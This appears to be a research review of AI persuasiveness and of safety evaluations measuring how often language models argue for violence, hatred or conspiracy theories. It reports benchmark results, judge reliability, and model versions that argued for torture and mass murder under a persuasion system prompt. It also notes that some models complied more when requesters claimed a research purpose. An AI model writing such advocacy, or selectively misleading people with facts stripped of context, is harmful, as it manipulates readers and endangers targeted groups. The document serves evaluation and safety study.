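|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a £1,000 prize. Afterwards, 43 of them came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Their persuasive effect rose to 9.7 points, a gain too small to distinguish from chance, and the models' effect was still 4.1 points larger.

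A debater's typical reply was 54 words long and took 95 seconds, while the models wrote 294 words in under a second. The coached debaters caught up only when the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The difference was then 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

In September 2026 the team contacted participants again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the effect of one conversation with a model had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. The experiment did not test the effect of talking to the same persuader every week.

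Earlier studies comparing the persuasiveness of models and people had mixed results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) reports too little evidence of an overall difference between the two. Newer models may account for some of the change since then. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), four models from 2025 had more than twice the effect of real campaign advertisements on one issue (0.136 against 0.059 scale points). Older models had only matched such advertisements.

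### Good prose or many claims

The slowed-down models are the best available test of whether fluency itself persuades. They still wrote clean, coherent English, but could make only about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. They did not keep their persuasive edge, which suggests that fluency alone had not produced it.

Participants' ratings fit the same explanation. Limiting the models lowered their scores for strength of argument and for how much people felt they had learned by about 12 points each, but lowered their scores for being enjoyable or understanding by only 6 or 7. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims closely predicted the persuasive effect (R² = 0.89, where 1 is perfect). When Hackenburg and colleagues analysed the numbers of claims and words together, the number of claims was more strongly related to persuasion. The models also used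 fewer emphatic words than the humans did.

Fluency may still matter, since elite debaters also write well and the experiment therefore compared competent writers with each other. Text that is hard to follow would probably fail to persuade however many claims it contained. Length and speed also changed together, and long, rapid replies may leave people less time to think of objections. The safest reading is that persuasion requires good prose, but once the prose is good, the amount of apparent evidence matters more.

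Apparent evidence is enough to persuade people because they are poor at checking it as they read. In the same experiments, participants' sense that their partner had made things up barely correlated with the share of claims that were false (0.05). Participants also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

### Reading a single text

An essay can't answer a reader's objections as they arise, and its reader doesn't have to reply. In a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. A message by GPT-4o moved them by 6.1 points and one by GPT-4.5 by 6.9. Conversations with the same models moved people 2.9 and 3.6 points more, so the messages had about two-thirds of the conversations' effect. A typical essay is much longer than 200 words, so it could hold more claims but might also lose more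 readers.

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, tested static text from an earlier generation of models. They took six short articles from covert propaganda campaigns probably backed by the Iranian or Russian state. One argued that most US drone strikes in the Middle East had hit civilians. They then had GPT-3 write articles on the same topics. In December 2021, 8,221 American adults said whether they agreed with each article's main point, sometimes after reading an article on it and sometimes without reading one.

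Among people who had read nothing on the topic, 24.4 per cent agreed with the propaganda's claims, compared with 47.4 per cent of those who read the real propaganda and 43.5 per cent of those who read GPT-3's version. Two of the 18 generated articles failed to make the intended point, and without them the difference between the human and machine-written articles was no longer significant. When the researchers tidied the samples they gave the model, the result was similar, with 46.4 per cent agreeing.

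These percentages count people who agreed, so they are not comparable with shifts on a 100-point scale. The articles also dealt with distant events on which many readers probably had no firm view, and a single assertion can be enough to persuade such readers. The human propaganda contained typing and grammar errors, and only 52.4 per cent of readers thought it well written. At least as many thought GPT-3's articles were well written, yet those articles did not persuade more people, which is another small sign that writing quality was not the deciding factor.

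GPT-3 is now several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest. *Generative propaganda* (2025), a later study by Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, used articles about the war in Ukraine from a real state-backed propaganda website, comparing those published before and after the site adopted AI tools. The 880 American participants found both sets about equally persuasive and credible, according to PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*. The site gained mainly in the number and range of its articles.

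### Whether generated extremist text passes as real

Studies of text closer to advocacy of mass harm have asked experts whether it looks genuine. In *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?* (2024), Baele and two colleagues fine-tuned a model to imitate paragraphs from magazines by the Islamic State group (ISIS) and posts from forums for "incels", men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships. They showed real and synthetic samples to academics who had published research on this language.

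The experts struggled to tell the fake ISIS paragraphs from the real ones. At first they did not know that any of the samples were synthetic, and the team reported in an article for CREST that 87 per cent of judgements on the fake paragraphs attributed them to ISIS, one point more than for the real paragraphs. Even after the researchers told them, the experts did only slightly better than guessing.

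However, people had selected and edited the samples. The model produced a lot of obvious junk, and most of the rest needed small corrections by someone who knew the jargon, such as fixing a geographical mistake. It was good at insults and short anecdotes but became less coherent as a text grew longer, so it was worst at sustained argument. Models from before the end of 2022 had this weakness, but long answers from current assistants show that it has largely gone.

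Credibility in this sense also differs from persuasion. An expert can mistake a paragraph for real ISIS propaganda without becoming any more sympathetic to ISIS. Sounding authentic might still make a text more persuasive to sympathisers, who distrust outsiders, as McGuffie and Newhouse pointed out. It might make the text less persuasive to general readers, because they can easily recognise and reject writing that sounds like ISIS.

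### From false beliefs to hostile policies

Advocacy of mass harm often rests on a story about a secret plot, so evidence that models can make people believe in plots is more relevant here than evidence that they can change views on tax or transport. For *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each participant then discussed the theory with a model told to argue for or against it.

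With the standard August 2024 version of GPT-4o, arguing for the theory raised belief by 11.9 points and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.9. The difference in size was not significant, so the truth had no clear advantage on average. Newer models had larger effects in the last of the four experiments. Belief rose by 23.2 points with Claude Opus 4.6, 20.9 with Grok 4 and 16.1 with Gemini 3 Pro, but fell by 14.0 with GPT-5.2, which usually would not argue for the theory. These figures compare belief before and after the conversation. The last experiment had no control group because earlier experiments had found almost no change in people who talked about something else.

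When GPT-4o was told to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief in conspiracy theories less, by 4.6 points, but lowered belief almost as much as before. But even in the two experiments without that instruction, belief rose by about 11 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. A model can mislead by picking true facts that support one side and leaving out their context. An essay against a minority could do this with real crimes, and a fact-checker who checked every line might find little to correct.

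People were more careful about what they would say in public. Costello and colleagues had participants draft a social media post before and after the conversation. Arguments against a theory cut the share who would post in its favour by about 24 percentage points. Arguments for it raised that share by less than 9 points with the two most effective models, and neither rise was statistically significant. This is only partly reassuring for advocacy of mass harm, because someone who privately comes to approve of violence may never write about it, and Benesch counts condoning violence as part of the danger.

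Believing in a plot is very different from supporting violence against the supposed plotters. The theories people chose included ones about the Kennedy assassination and the moon landing, which give people no reason to attack their neighbours. A study on refugees is more relevant to attitudes towards a vulnerable group, though it pushed those attitudes in a favourable direction.

*Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments with 1,358 people, using gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model corrected misconceptions with facts, interviewed people about their own views, encouraged empathy, or led them through a role-play as a person fleeing home. A control group discussed cats and dogs. The researchers separately measured general perceptions of refugees (such as warmth and trustworthiness),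 willingness to support them, and endorsement of policies that help them.

Role-play worked best. In the first British experiment it raised support by 9.7 points and policy endorsement by 5.7. In Kenya it raised support by 12.6 points and policy endorsement by 6.0. It also raised support more than a written flyer of facts about refugees did, by 7.5 points in Britain and 8.4 in Kenya. Perceptions of refugees did not change significantly in any of the experiments.

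The conclusion that perceptions are stable goes a little further than the data. In the first British experiment, the estimate for role-play was a rise of 3.9 points with a standard error of 2.4, which is compatible with no change but also with a rise of more than 8 points. The perception questions also used a coarser five-point scale. A third experiment, also in Britain, followed people up after two weeks and found positive but statistically uncertain effects on support and policy.

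Correcting misconceptions with facts made no significant difference in Britain, although it helped in Kenya. If attitudes to an outside group depend more on identity and feelings of threat than on information, presenting many claims may change them less than it changes views on ordinary policy questions. The model was also much smaller than those in the contest with debaters, so it may just have been worse at using facts.

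Bashardoust and colleagues also found that people's policy views changed while their opinion of the group apparently stayed much the same. By analogy, a text might win support for expelling a minority without making readers more hostile to its members, perhaps by presenting expulsion as a sad necessity. A test that measured only prejudice would miss this. But the researchers were appealing to compassion, which most people approve of, and arguing against a group may not work as well.

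### What researchers cannot ethically test

Kowal and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, note that human experiments on sensitive topics face practical and ethical obstacles. Simulating readers with another language model avoids the risk of convincing real people, but the researchers point out that simulations cannot fully reproduce how people reason or how easily they are persuaded.

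Testing whether an essay can persuade people to condone killing a minority is difficult in practice. For the ten issues in their first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues picked positions with moderate public support so that opinions could move in both directions. Support for killing a minority would start close to zero in most populations. If 2 per cent of readers would condone it and an essay raised that to 3 per cent, a researcher would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. If the effect were real, the experiment would have led about 38 more people to condone mass killing.

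Debriefing can undo some harm. Goldstein and colleagues told participants afterwards that the articles came from propaganda sources and might be false. Costello and colleagues had a fresh copy of GPT-4o rebut every false claim in a second conversation. After standard GPT-4o had argued for a theory, this correction lowered average belief to 3.2 points below where it had started.

That result makes experiments on false beliefs easier to defend, but it would not justify one on mass harm. Average belief can fall below its starting point while a few people remain convinced, and with violence the concern is those few. The correction also worked on factual errors, whereas the claim that a group deserves to die is a moral judgement, which can't be checked against facts.

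A successful experiment would also be dangerous because it would produce a text shown to persuade people. The UK AI Security Institute, which supported the contest with debaters, does not share most of the transcripts, partly because anyone could use conversations labelled with their results to train a more persuasive model.

We can still only infer how persuasive machine-written advocacy of mass harm would be. Models can clearly shift ordinary political opinions and belief in false conspiracy theories, and a short text keeps much of that effect. It is much less certain that they could overcome a reader's objection to killing. Kowal and colleagues studied whether a model will try to persuade, which can be tested without human readers.

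## How often models write it when asked

In researchers' tests, some models argue for serious violence in response to almost every request, and others almost never do. The rate also varies with the model's release date and the wording of the request. The best measurements cover short replies in a conversation. Evidence on longer texts and on hatred of particular groups comes from tests designed for other purposes, with cruder scoring.

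### The Attempt to Persuade Eval

The Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE) is the closest thing to a direct test. Researchers from FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, and several universities describe it in *It's the Thought that Counts*. They drew up 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories:

- harmless facts, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun
- harmless opinions, such as which food is best
- claims on divisive social and political issues, in 50 opposing pairs
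- conspiracy theories
- calls to weaken human control over AI systems
- acts that almost everyone regards as harmful, with 20 statements each on physical violence, mass murder, torture, human trafficking and the sexual assault of minors

Language models drafted the statements, and the researchers checked them. For the harmful acts, the researchers used a model whose safeguards they had removed, because many ordinary models would not write such statements.

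Each statement becomes the subject of a conversation:

1. GPT-4o plays a listener whose belief in the statement is between 0 and 20 out of 100. It writes an opening message in that character, which on the harmful topics is an objection.
2. The model under test has a system prompt telling it to persuade this person that the statement is right. It reads the message and replies.
3. Another copy of GPT-4o acts as judge. It reads the conversation and marks the latest reply 1 if it tries to persuade the listener in the requested direction, and 0 if it does not. GPT-4o mini separately checks for refusals.
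4. The listener answers, and the exchange continues for three rounds in all.

A reply can be an attempt, a refusal or neither, for example when a model explains how police investigate a crime instead of recommending the crime. The main results use only the first reply. Attempts became less common in later replies, as conversations drifted off the subject or turned into flattery.

The researchers count attempts instead of successes partly because testing such persuasion on real people is ethically difficult. A single failure also proves little, because a reply that fails to persuade one person may persuade another, and a model can easily produce thousands of replies.

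The drawback of yes-or-no scoring is that a weak argument counts as much as a strong one. The researchers also tested whether the judge could grade persuasive strength. They told models to persuade at different intensities and asked the judge to identify each intensity on a 100-point scale. The judge did barely better than chance and often gave the same few scores, such as 85, so the researchers used yes-or-no scoring instead.

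### Whether the judge can be trusted

To check the judge, three researchers labelled a sample of replies by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. They left out plain refusals as too easy. The judge agreed with the majority of them on 84 per cent of the replies, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.66. Kappa discounts the agreement that two raters would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

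Chance alone would have produced about 53 per cent agreement, and the judge's agreement was roughly two-thirds of the way from there to 100 per cent. The sample deliberately included many unusual cases, which made the check harder than the test itself.

On the harmful topics alone, the judge's agreement with the three people was lower, at 77 per cent, with a kappa of 0.55. The people agreed with one another better on these topics than overall, so ambiguous replies are probably not the main reason. The judge seems to have been less reliable on the topics where the results matter most.

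The overall finding does not depend on one judge. The team later had five models judge the same GPT-4o conversations on harmful topics, and the attempt rates they reported ranged from 56 to 65 per cent. With Gemini 2.5 Pro playing the listener, the rates ranged from 57 to 74 per cent. A ten-point difference between two models on APE may therefore mean little, but the choice of judge is unlikely to explain a fifty-point difference.

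### Results for the models of 2025

Every model in the 2025 tests argued for all the harmless facts and opinions. Nearly all of them also argued for the divisive claims, the conspiracy theories and weaker human control over AI. Claude 3.5 Haiku and two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, were the only ones to turn down requests about divisive issues or human control. The models differed much more on the harmful acts:

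| Model, tested in 2025 | Attempts to argue for harmful acts |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini | On most topics |
| GPT-4o | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 to 35% |
| Claude Opus 4 | About 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | Over 15% on some kinds of harm, such as physical violence; refused on human trafficking |
| Qwen3-32B | Often replied without either persuading or refusing |
| o3, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.1 8B | Refused almost always |

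Smaller models were not consistently weaker in the results, although the researchers single them out as especially weak. Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku are both small and were among the most cautious, while the larger GPT-4o argued for most of the acts. Claude Opus 4 also made more attempts than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. A developer's post-training probably matters more than a model's size.

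The team broke GPT-4o's first replies down by type of harm in a separate comparison:

| Type of harm | Attempts | Refusals | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torture | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| Physical violence | 83% | 16% | 1% |
| Human trafficking | 67% | 32% | 1% |
| Sexual assault of minors | 54% | 39% | 7% |
| Mass murder | 48% | 38% | 14% |

Mass murder is the closest of these topics to advocacy of mass harm. GPT-4o argued for it about half the time, less often than it did for torture. The five attempt rates average 69 per cent, against 59 per cent in the main comparison and 64 per cent in the rerun with different judges. Results for the same model on the same category of topics can therefore differ by ten percentage points.

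Attempt rates can also differ greatly between versions of the same model, so a figure for "Gemini 2.5 Pro" is ambiguous without the version. Google released three versions between March and June 2025, and the May version had a very high attempt rate on harmful acts. The team reported this to Google. When it tested the June version on 4 August, the attempt rate had fallen by about 50 percentage points for physical violence and for the sexual assault of minors.

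### Arguing for an act and helping with it

The central finding of *It's the Thought that Counts* is that GPT-4o tried to persuade someone else to commit 59 of 100 harmful acts when told to, but refused to help the user commit any of the 100.

The gap is too large to be due to chance. With 100 topics, the margin of error on the first figure is about 10 percentage points either way, and a model that refuses all 100 requests probably has a true compliance rate below 4 per cent. GPT-4o would clearly recommend an atrocity, even though its safeguards stopped it from giving practical help with one.

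However, the two tests differed in more than the kind of help requested. In the persuasion test, the system prompt told the model to argue for the act and to try as hard as it could. In the other test, the system prompt only described a helpful assistant, and the request came from a user who admitted wanting to commit the act. GPT-4o may have been reacting partly to where the request appeared, how forceful it was, or the user's admission. A cleaner experiment would vary one of these at a time.

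The researchers reached the commercial models through developers' interfaces, where they could write the system prompt. People using a chat app usually can't do that, and the company running the app may add its own filters. A propagandist with an ordinary developer account would have the same access as the researchers.

### The February 2026 update

*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026), the team's study of newer models, found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for the harmful acts. Both also refused 15 to 20 per cent of requests about conspiracy theories and human control, whereas earlier models from the two companies had refused almost none.

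Gemini 3 Pro, by contrast, complied with almost all the requests, including those about mass murder and torture, though it did so far less often when set to reason for longer. Of the dozen models in the 2025 paper, only Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini had been more compliant on these topics. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash attempted requests much less often than Gemini 3 Pro, whereas in the previous generation the Flash model had attempted them more often than the Pro model. Kowal and colleagues describe the Gemini models' behaviour as erratic, and the releases they tested over a year show no steady trend towards refusal.

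According to Kowal and colleagues, Google also found in its own safety tests that Gemini 3 Pro had a greater propensity to manipulate than earlier models, but saw no evidence that it was better at it. The average odds of changing someone's belief roughly doubled from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3, but the error bars were so wide that the increase was not statistically significant. It is therefore unclear whether the newer model is better at manipulation.

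One objection to APE is that its instructions are artificial. They describe the conversation as a research study, which might make a model treat the exercise as harmless, and they urge the model to persuade at all costs. Kowal and colleagues removed both sentences and tested Gemini 3 Pro again. Given only a plain instruction to persuade, it still argued for the harmful acts 75 per cent of the time, somewhat less often than with the original wording.

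The 2025 tests had given similar results. When the team replaced the research framing with roles such as online debater, peer supporter or political strategist, the attempt rates of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B changed little. The instruction to persuade may matter much more than the framing around it. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) ran a version of APE without that instruction, and a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, never argued for the harmful acts. The comparison is loose because the models differ.

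The near-zero results are good evidence that developers can stop this behaviour, at least for requests like those in APE, but weaker evidence about requests that look different. The team told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic about its findings in 2025 and published the code, so a developer could have trained its models on very similar examples. A model trained this way could do well on APE without having learned to avoid the behaviour more generally.

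Nobody appears to have published APE results for later models, so the test doesn't show how often the leading models of late 2026 would comply. Gemini's record is a good reason not to assume they have kept improving.

### The ADL's test of open-weight models

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that fights antisemitism, has run two tests on hatred of a particular group. ADL's *The Safety Divide* covers 17 open-weight models from companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft and Alibaba. Researchers gave each model 10 requests, repeating each request 10 times, for a total of 1,700 responses. They also tested two closed models for comparison, including GPT-5, which came out in August 2025.

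A request for Holocaust denial material produced harmful content in 14 per cent of responses. This request is much closer to persuasive hateful writing than the requests for practical information, because the writer has to make a case. Requests about untraceable guns and silencers produced harmful content in 68 per cent of responses, and a request for the addresses of synagogues and the nearest gun shops did so in 44 per cent, although the addresses were mostly wrong.

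ADL combined three measurements into a "guardrail score". The refusal rate is the share of responses containing phrases typical of a refusal. The evasion rate is the share with phrases such as a disclaimer that the content is purely educational. The harmful content rate comes from a search for words connected with violence, crime, hate speech and similar subjects. The formula is:

score = W₁ × refusal rate + (1 − W₁ − W₂) × (1 − harmful rate) + W₂ × (1 − evasion rate)

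W₁ and W₂ are weights that depend on the request. For example, refusal has a lot of weight when the request is for bomb-making instructions, and less when the request sounds like research. Microsoft's Phi-4 had the best score, 84 out of 100, and Google's Gemma-3 had the worst, 57.

This score is a poor measure of calm advocacy. If W₁ is 0.5 and W₂ is 0.2, a model that always writes a polite essay denying the Holocaust, with no disclaimers and none of the listed words, scores 0.5, because it loses marks only for never refusing. A model that always answers the same request with an accurate history of the Holocaust scores only 0.2, because it also loses the marks for harmful content by using words such as "murder" and "racist".

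ADL also had people review responses, which should have caught some of these mistakes, but it acknowledges that others may remain. It notes that refusing everything can inflate a model's score. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 99 largely because it declined nearly every request, and the researchers left it out of most of the results.

None of the open-weight models refused a request involving an old antisemitic conspiracy theory, which ADL calls a profound failure. But a model can respond by debunking the theory, so the lack of refusals doesn't show how many responses promoted it.

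The ADL researchers describe the work as an exploratory case study. They chose a small set of models and requests, and they do not report settings that affect output, such as randomness. The scores are a reasonable warning that open-weight models vary a lot, but they are unsuitable for estimating how often a model will write persuasive antisemitism.

### The ADL's AI Index

*Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) reports on ADL's second, much larger test, which consisted of more than 25,000 chats between August and October 2025. The chats covered 37 subjects in three areas: bias against Jews, bias against Zionists or Zionism, and extremist narratives. Human and AI evaluators assessed the answers.

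Gizmodo's *The CEO of the ADL Said Elon Musk Was the Henry Ford* lists most of the versions, and JNS's *‘Early enough’ to stop artificial intelligence from having social media’s Jew-hatred problem*, an article from a Jewish news agency, gives the scores out of 100:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude (Sonnet 4) | 80 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5) | 57 |
| DeepSeek (R1) | 50 |
| Gemini (2.5) | 49 |
| Llama (4) | 31 |
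| Grok | 21 |

These scores measure how well a model recognises and counters hateful ideas, not how often it writes them on request. Grok's score of 21 therefore does not mean that it complied 79 per cent of the time. Models scored higher for refusing a hateful request and explaining why than for complying. That makes sense for a test of everyday use, but a low score could reflect weak explanations as well as hateful output.

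Models did best on survey questions and worst when asked to summarise documents. In one exercise, researchers asked for a summary of an article denying the Holocaust and for talking points supporting the article. According to ADL, some models responded to requests of this kind by giving arguments for hateful theories, without offering counterarguments or flagging any problem. Some also wrote antisemitic video scripts in response to fairly simple requests.

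Many people have innocent reasons to frame a request as a summary. The results suggest that a model may reject a hateful claim when asked its opinion but still write a well-organised argument for it when the request looks like office work.

The index is limited as evidence of whether models advocate violence. Most importantly, a model can fail by repeating a myth about bankers without recommending harm to anyone. ADL also designed the chats to resemble those of average users, not people with bad intentions. The overall score depends on what counts as bias, and Gizmodo stresses that antisemitic and anti-Zionist rhetoric are different.

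### SocialHarmBench

*SocialHarmBench* (Pandey, Le and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models with 585 requests about political and social harm, many based on historical events in 34 countries. The requests fall into seven categories, including propaganda, false history, human rights violations and war crimes. Some ask for text, such as a poster campaign or a textbook chapter, and others ask for plans or software.

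An automatic grader taken from an earlier benchmark, HarmBench, decided whether each response fulfilled the harmful request. These are its results for plain requests, as percentages, in four of the categories:

| Model | False history | Propaganda | Human rights violations | War crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 62.5 | 59.5 | 28.2 | 30.4 |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 45.3 | 31.1 | 11.7 | 6.3 |
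| Gemma 3 12B | 35.9 | 21.6 | 7.8 | 10.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35.9 | 16.2 | 17.5 | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.1 | 25.7 | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4o | 28.1 | 20.3 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.9 | 17.6 | 4.9 | 6.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 1.3 |

Every model wrote false history and propaganda more often than it helped with war crimes. GPT-4o complied with 18 of 64 requests for false history, 15 of 74 for propaganda, and 1 of 79 about war crimes. This resembles the gap in APE between arguing for an act and helping with it, though a different team ran this test with different requests. But models may simply refuse the worst requests most often, and a poster that equates dissent with treason is a much milder request than a plan for attacking civilians.

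The abstract gives far higher figures for Mistral 7B, up to 97 or 98 per cent. The rates for plain requests were 49 to 63 per cent in the same three categories, so the higher figures appear to come from runs in which the researchers attacked the model's safeguards. The category figures are safer to use than the overall scores, which are puzzling. Mistral's overall score is 27.7 per cent, which is lower than its rate in any single category and so can't be an average of them.

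Pandey and colleagues also scored responses with StrongREJECT, a grader that considers how convincing and specific a response is. That should suit persuasive text better than a keyword search. The two graders often give different scores. For human rights violations, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 17.5 with HarmBench and 26.7 with StrongREJECT. For false history, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 21.9 with HarmBench and 13.8 with StrongREJECT. StrongREJECT gives partial credit, so its scores are not the share of requests a model complied with.

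The paper's claims about geography need more caution. It finds the highest rates for requests about Latin America, the United States and the United Kingdom, but the set contains only 169 mentions of countries, or about five per country. A few unusually easy requests could make one region look much worse than another.

### Later tests on terrorism and extremism

Some newer tests cover models from 2026, but they measure help with terrorism or how a conversation develops. In a pilot published in mid-2026, the counter-terrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests for help with terrorist activity. The models refused outright in 57 per cent of cases, according to *Guardrails Under Test*, an article in a journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. In another 15 per cent, they warned that the request was dangerous but supplied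 the content anyway.

Responses of this mixed kind can inflate a count of refusals. A program that looks for typical refusal phrases would count many of them as refusals, although the user got everything requested. It would make the same mistake with an essay that opens with an easily deleted sentence condemning hatred and then makes the hateful case at length.

Compliance also depended heavily on the stated purpose of the request. It rose from 17 to 42 per cent when the requester claimed to be a researcher instead of stating a wish to do harm, with the technical content unchanged. A benchmark of openly malicious requests would therefore have missed much of what these models would provide. The sample included two models whose safeguards had been deliberately removed, which raised the averages a little.

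*Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* (Kitson, 2026) reports on a larger run in October 2026, in which 60 per cent of more than 130 systems failed. Because this figure is a share of systems rather than responses, it does not mean that compliance had risen since the pilot.

The Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the response to the 2019 attacks on two New Zealand mosques, has built a benchmark called Elevate. Jankowicz (2026) interviewed the foundation's adviser Mackenzie Rice about it in November 2026 for *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* The foundation tested 11 chatbots in conversations with people who were seeking extremist information or airing grievances. A chatbot failed a conversation if most judges thought it should fail. One of the main criteria was that the chatbot must not endorse or introduce violent ideas.

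Elevate deals with people whom a sympathetic listener might draw towards violence, and who did not ask for propaganda. A model could be good at calming such people and still write a manifesto for a user who requests one as a writing task.

### Long arguments against a named group

None of these tests isolates the kind of text at issue here, a long, well-argued case for violence against a named group. APE measures persuasion and includes mass murder among its topics, but hatred of an ethnic or religious group is not one of its five kinds of harm. Models in APE also write replies to one reluctant listener, not an essay that could circulate on its own.

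Models might have complied more or less often if the requests had named a minority group. Developers have had plenty of reason to train models to protect minorities, so models may refuse a request that names one more readily than a request about strangers in general. But an essay on why a minority threatens the nation may describe no specific crime, so a model could be less likely to refuse it than an instruction to torture someone.

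The ADL's tests do involve a named group, but they provide little evidence about advocacy of violence. In SocialHarmBench, the requests for false history are the closest in form, because some are for scholarly articles or textbook chapters that minimise or excuse past atrocities. A text that excuses an old massacre could help to justify a new one, but it does not recommend one.

*When Agents Persuade* (2026) studied long propaganda on less dangerous subjects. Researchers had GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small 3 write propaganda-style articles on points taken from 1,000 published articles, about half of which were propaganda. The task did not require the models to call for violence, so the results don't show what they would do if asked to.

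Better scoring would also help. *XGUARD* (Abishethvarman, Chandna and colleagues, 2025) grades responses to 3,840 requests about extremism on five levels of danger, from 0 to 4, instead of calling each one safe or unsafe. A graded scale makes sense because extremist output ranges from ideological rhetoric to explicit instructions for violence. But if the top levels went only to practical instructions, a highly persuasive essay in favour of genocide would be rated fairly harmless.

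To test this properly, researchers would ask models for essays of realistic length and change only the group, the stated purpose or the severity of the conclusion between requests. People who know extremist writing would then judge whether each text advocates violence and how well it is argued, without knowing which model wrote it. The researchers would have to keep the texts private. They would also need to repeat the test with every major release, because a new version can undo an improvement within months.

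Until someone does this, the existing results suggest that a model that readily argues for mass murder in conversation, as GPT-4o did in 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro did in early 2026, would probably write an essay arguing for it too. They don't show whether a model that refuses in APE would also refuse when the same case for violence is presented as coursework.

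## Why a model may argue for violence it would refuse to help plan

GPT-4o argued for most of the harmful acts in APE but refused to help the user commit any of them. The likeliest explanation is that refusal training covers practical help much better than persuasion, so a request to argue a case passes as an ordinary writing task. This is an inference. The developers of the leading models don't publish their safety training data, and no published experiment appears to have traced the gap to its cause. Researchers have, however, studied several weaknesses in refusal that could contribute:

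| Proposed explanation | Evidence that the weakness exists | Evidence that it causes this gap |
|---|---|---|
| Safety examples leave persuasion uncovered | Moderate, from public datasets | Indirect, but it fits best |
| Training to be helpful competes with training to avoid harm | Moderate | Indirect |
| Models represent harm and refusal separately | Strong, in small open-weight models | None yet |
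| Refusal depends on the first words of the reply | Strong, in models from 2023 and 2024 | Weak, because it affects both kinds of request |

### What pretraining supplies

A model can write a persuasive essay in favour of violence against a minority because the text it learns to predict during pretraining includes sermons, newspaper columns, debate speeches and manifestos.

Extremist writing makes up very little of pretraining data. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort three million web pages from three collections that developers use for pretraining. They separated pages that promote hate or violence from pages that discuss or oppose them, such as news reports, histories and campaigns against extremism.

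| Collection | Pages promoting hate or violence | Pages discussing or opposing it |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| C4 | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| FineWeb | 0.3% | 3.5% |

Even at 0.2 per cent, a billion pages would include two million that promote hate or violence. The percentages are rough because the sorting method makes many errors. In a test on 491 hand-labelled pages, it found only 61 per cent of the pages that promoted hate or violence, and 27 per cent of the pages it flagged were mistakes.

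C4 and FineWeb exclude pages that contain words on a list of hateful or sexual terms, yet their share of pages promoting hate or violence is no lower than Common Crawl's. A page that makes a hateful case in polite language would pass such a filter. Better filters would still leave some of the relevant knowledge in the data, because a historian who explains why genocidal propaganda worked has to set out its arguments, and a model can learn to argue persuasively from essays on other subjects, such as taxes.

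Mendu and colleagues also gave snippets from web pages to six models that had not gone through post-training, and had the models continue them. When a snippet already promoted hate or violence, the snippet and its continuation together did so 65 per cent of the time. The models added such content to other snippets 7 per cent of the time. The 65 per cent figure overstates how much new hateful text the models wrote, because it counts the snippet as well as the continuation.

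*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that safety training mostly makes a model more likely to give refusals it could already produce, and does not remove its ability to write harmful content. The argument rests partly on an analogy with research on reasoning, where similar training seems to change how often a model uses its skills more than it adds new ones.

### What post-training rewards

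In a common form of post-training, people compare pairs of replies and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each reply a score that predicts their choices:

probability that people prefer reply A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The probability is 50 per cent if the scores are equal and 88 per cent if A leads by two points. The developer then adjusts the language model to write higher-scoring replies.

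Most requests in this training are harmless, and the better reply is usually the one that does what the user asked. A student who asks for a speech in favour of school uniforms wants one that argues for them without repeated apologies. Over many such examples, the model learns to argue for whatever position the user requests.

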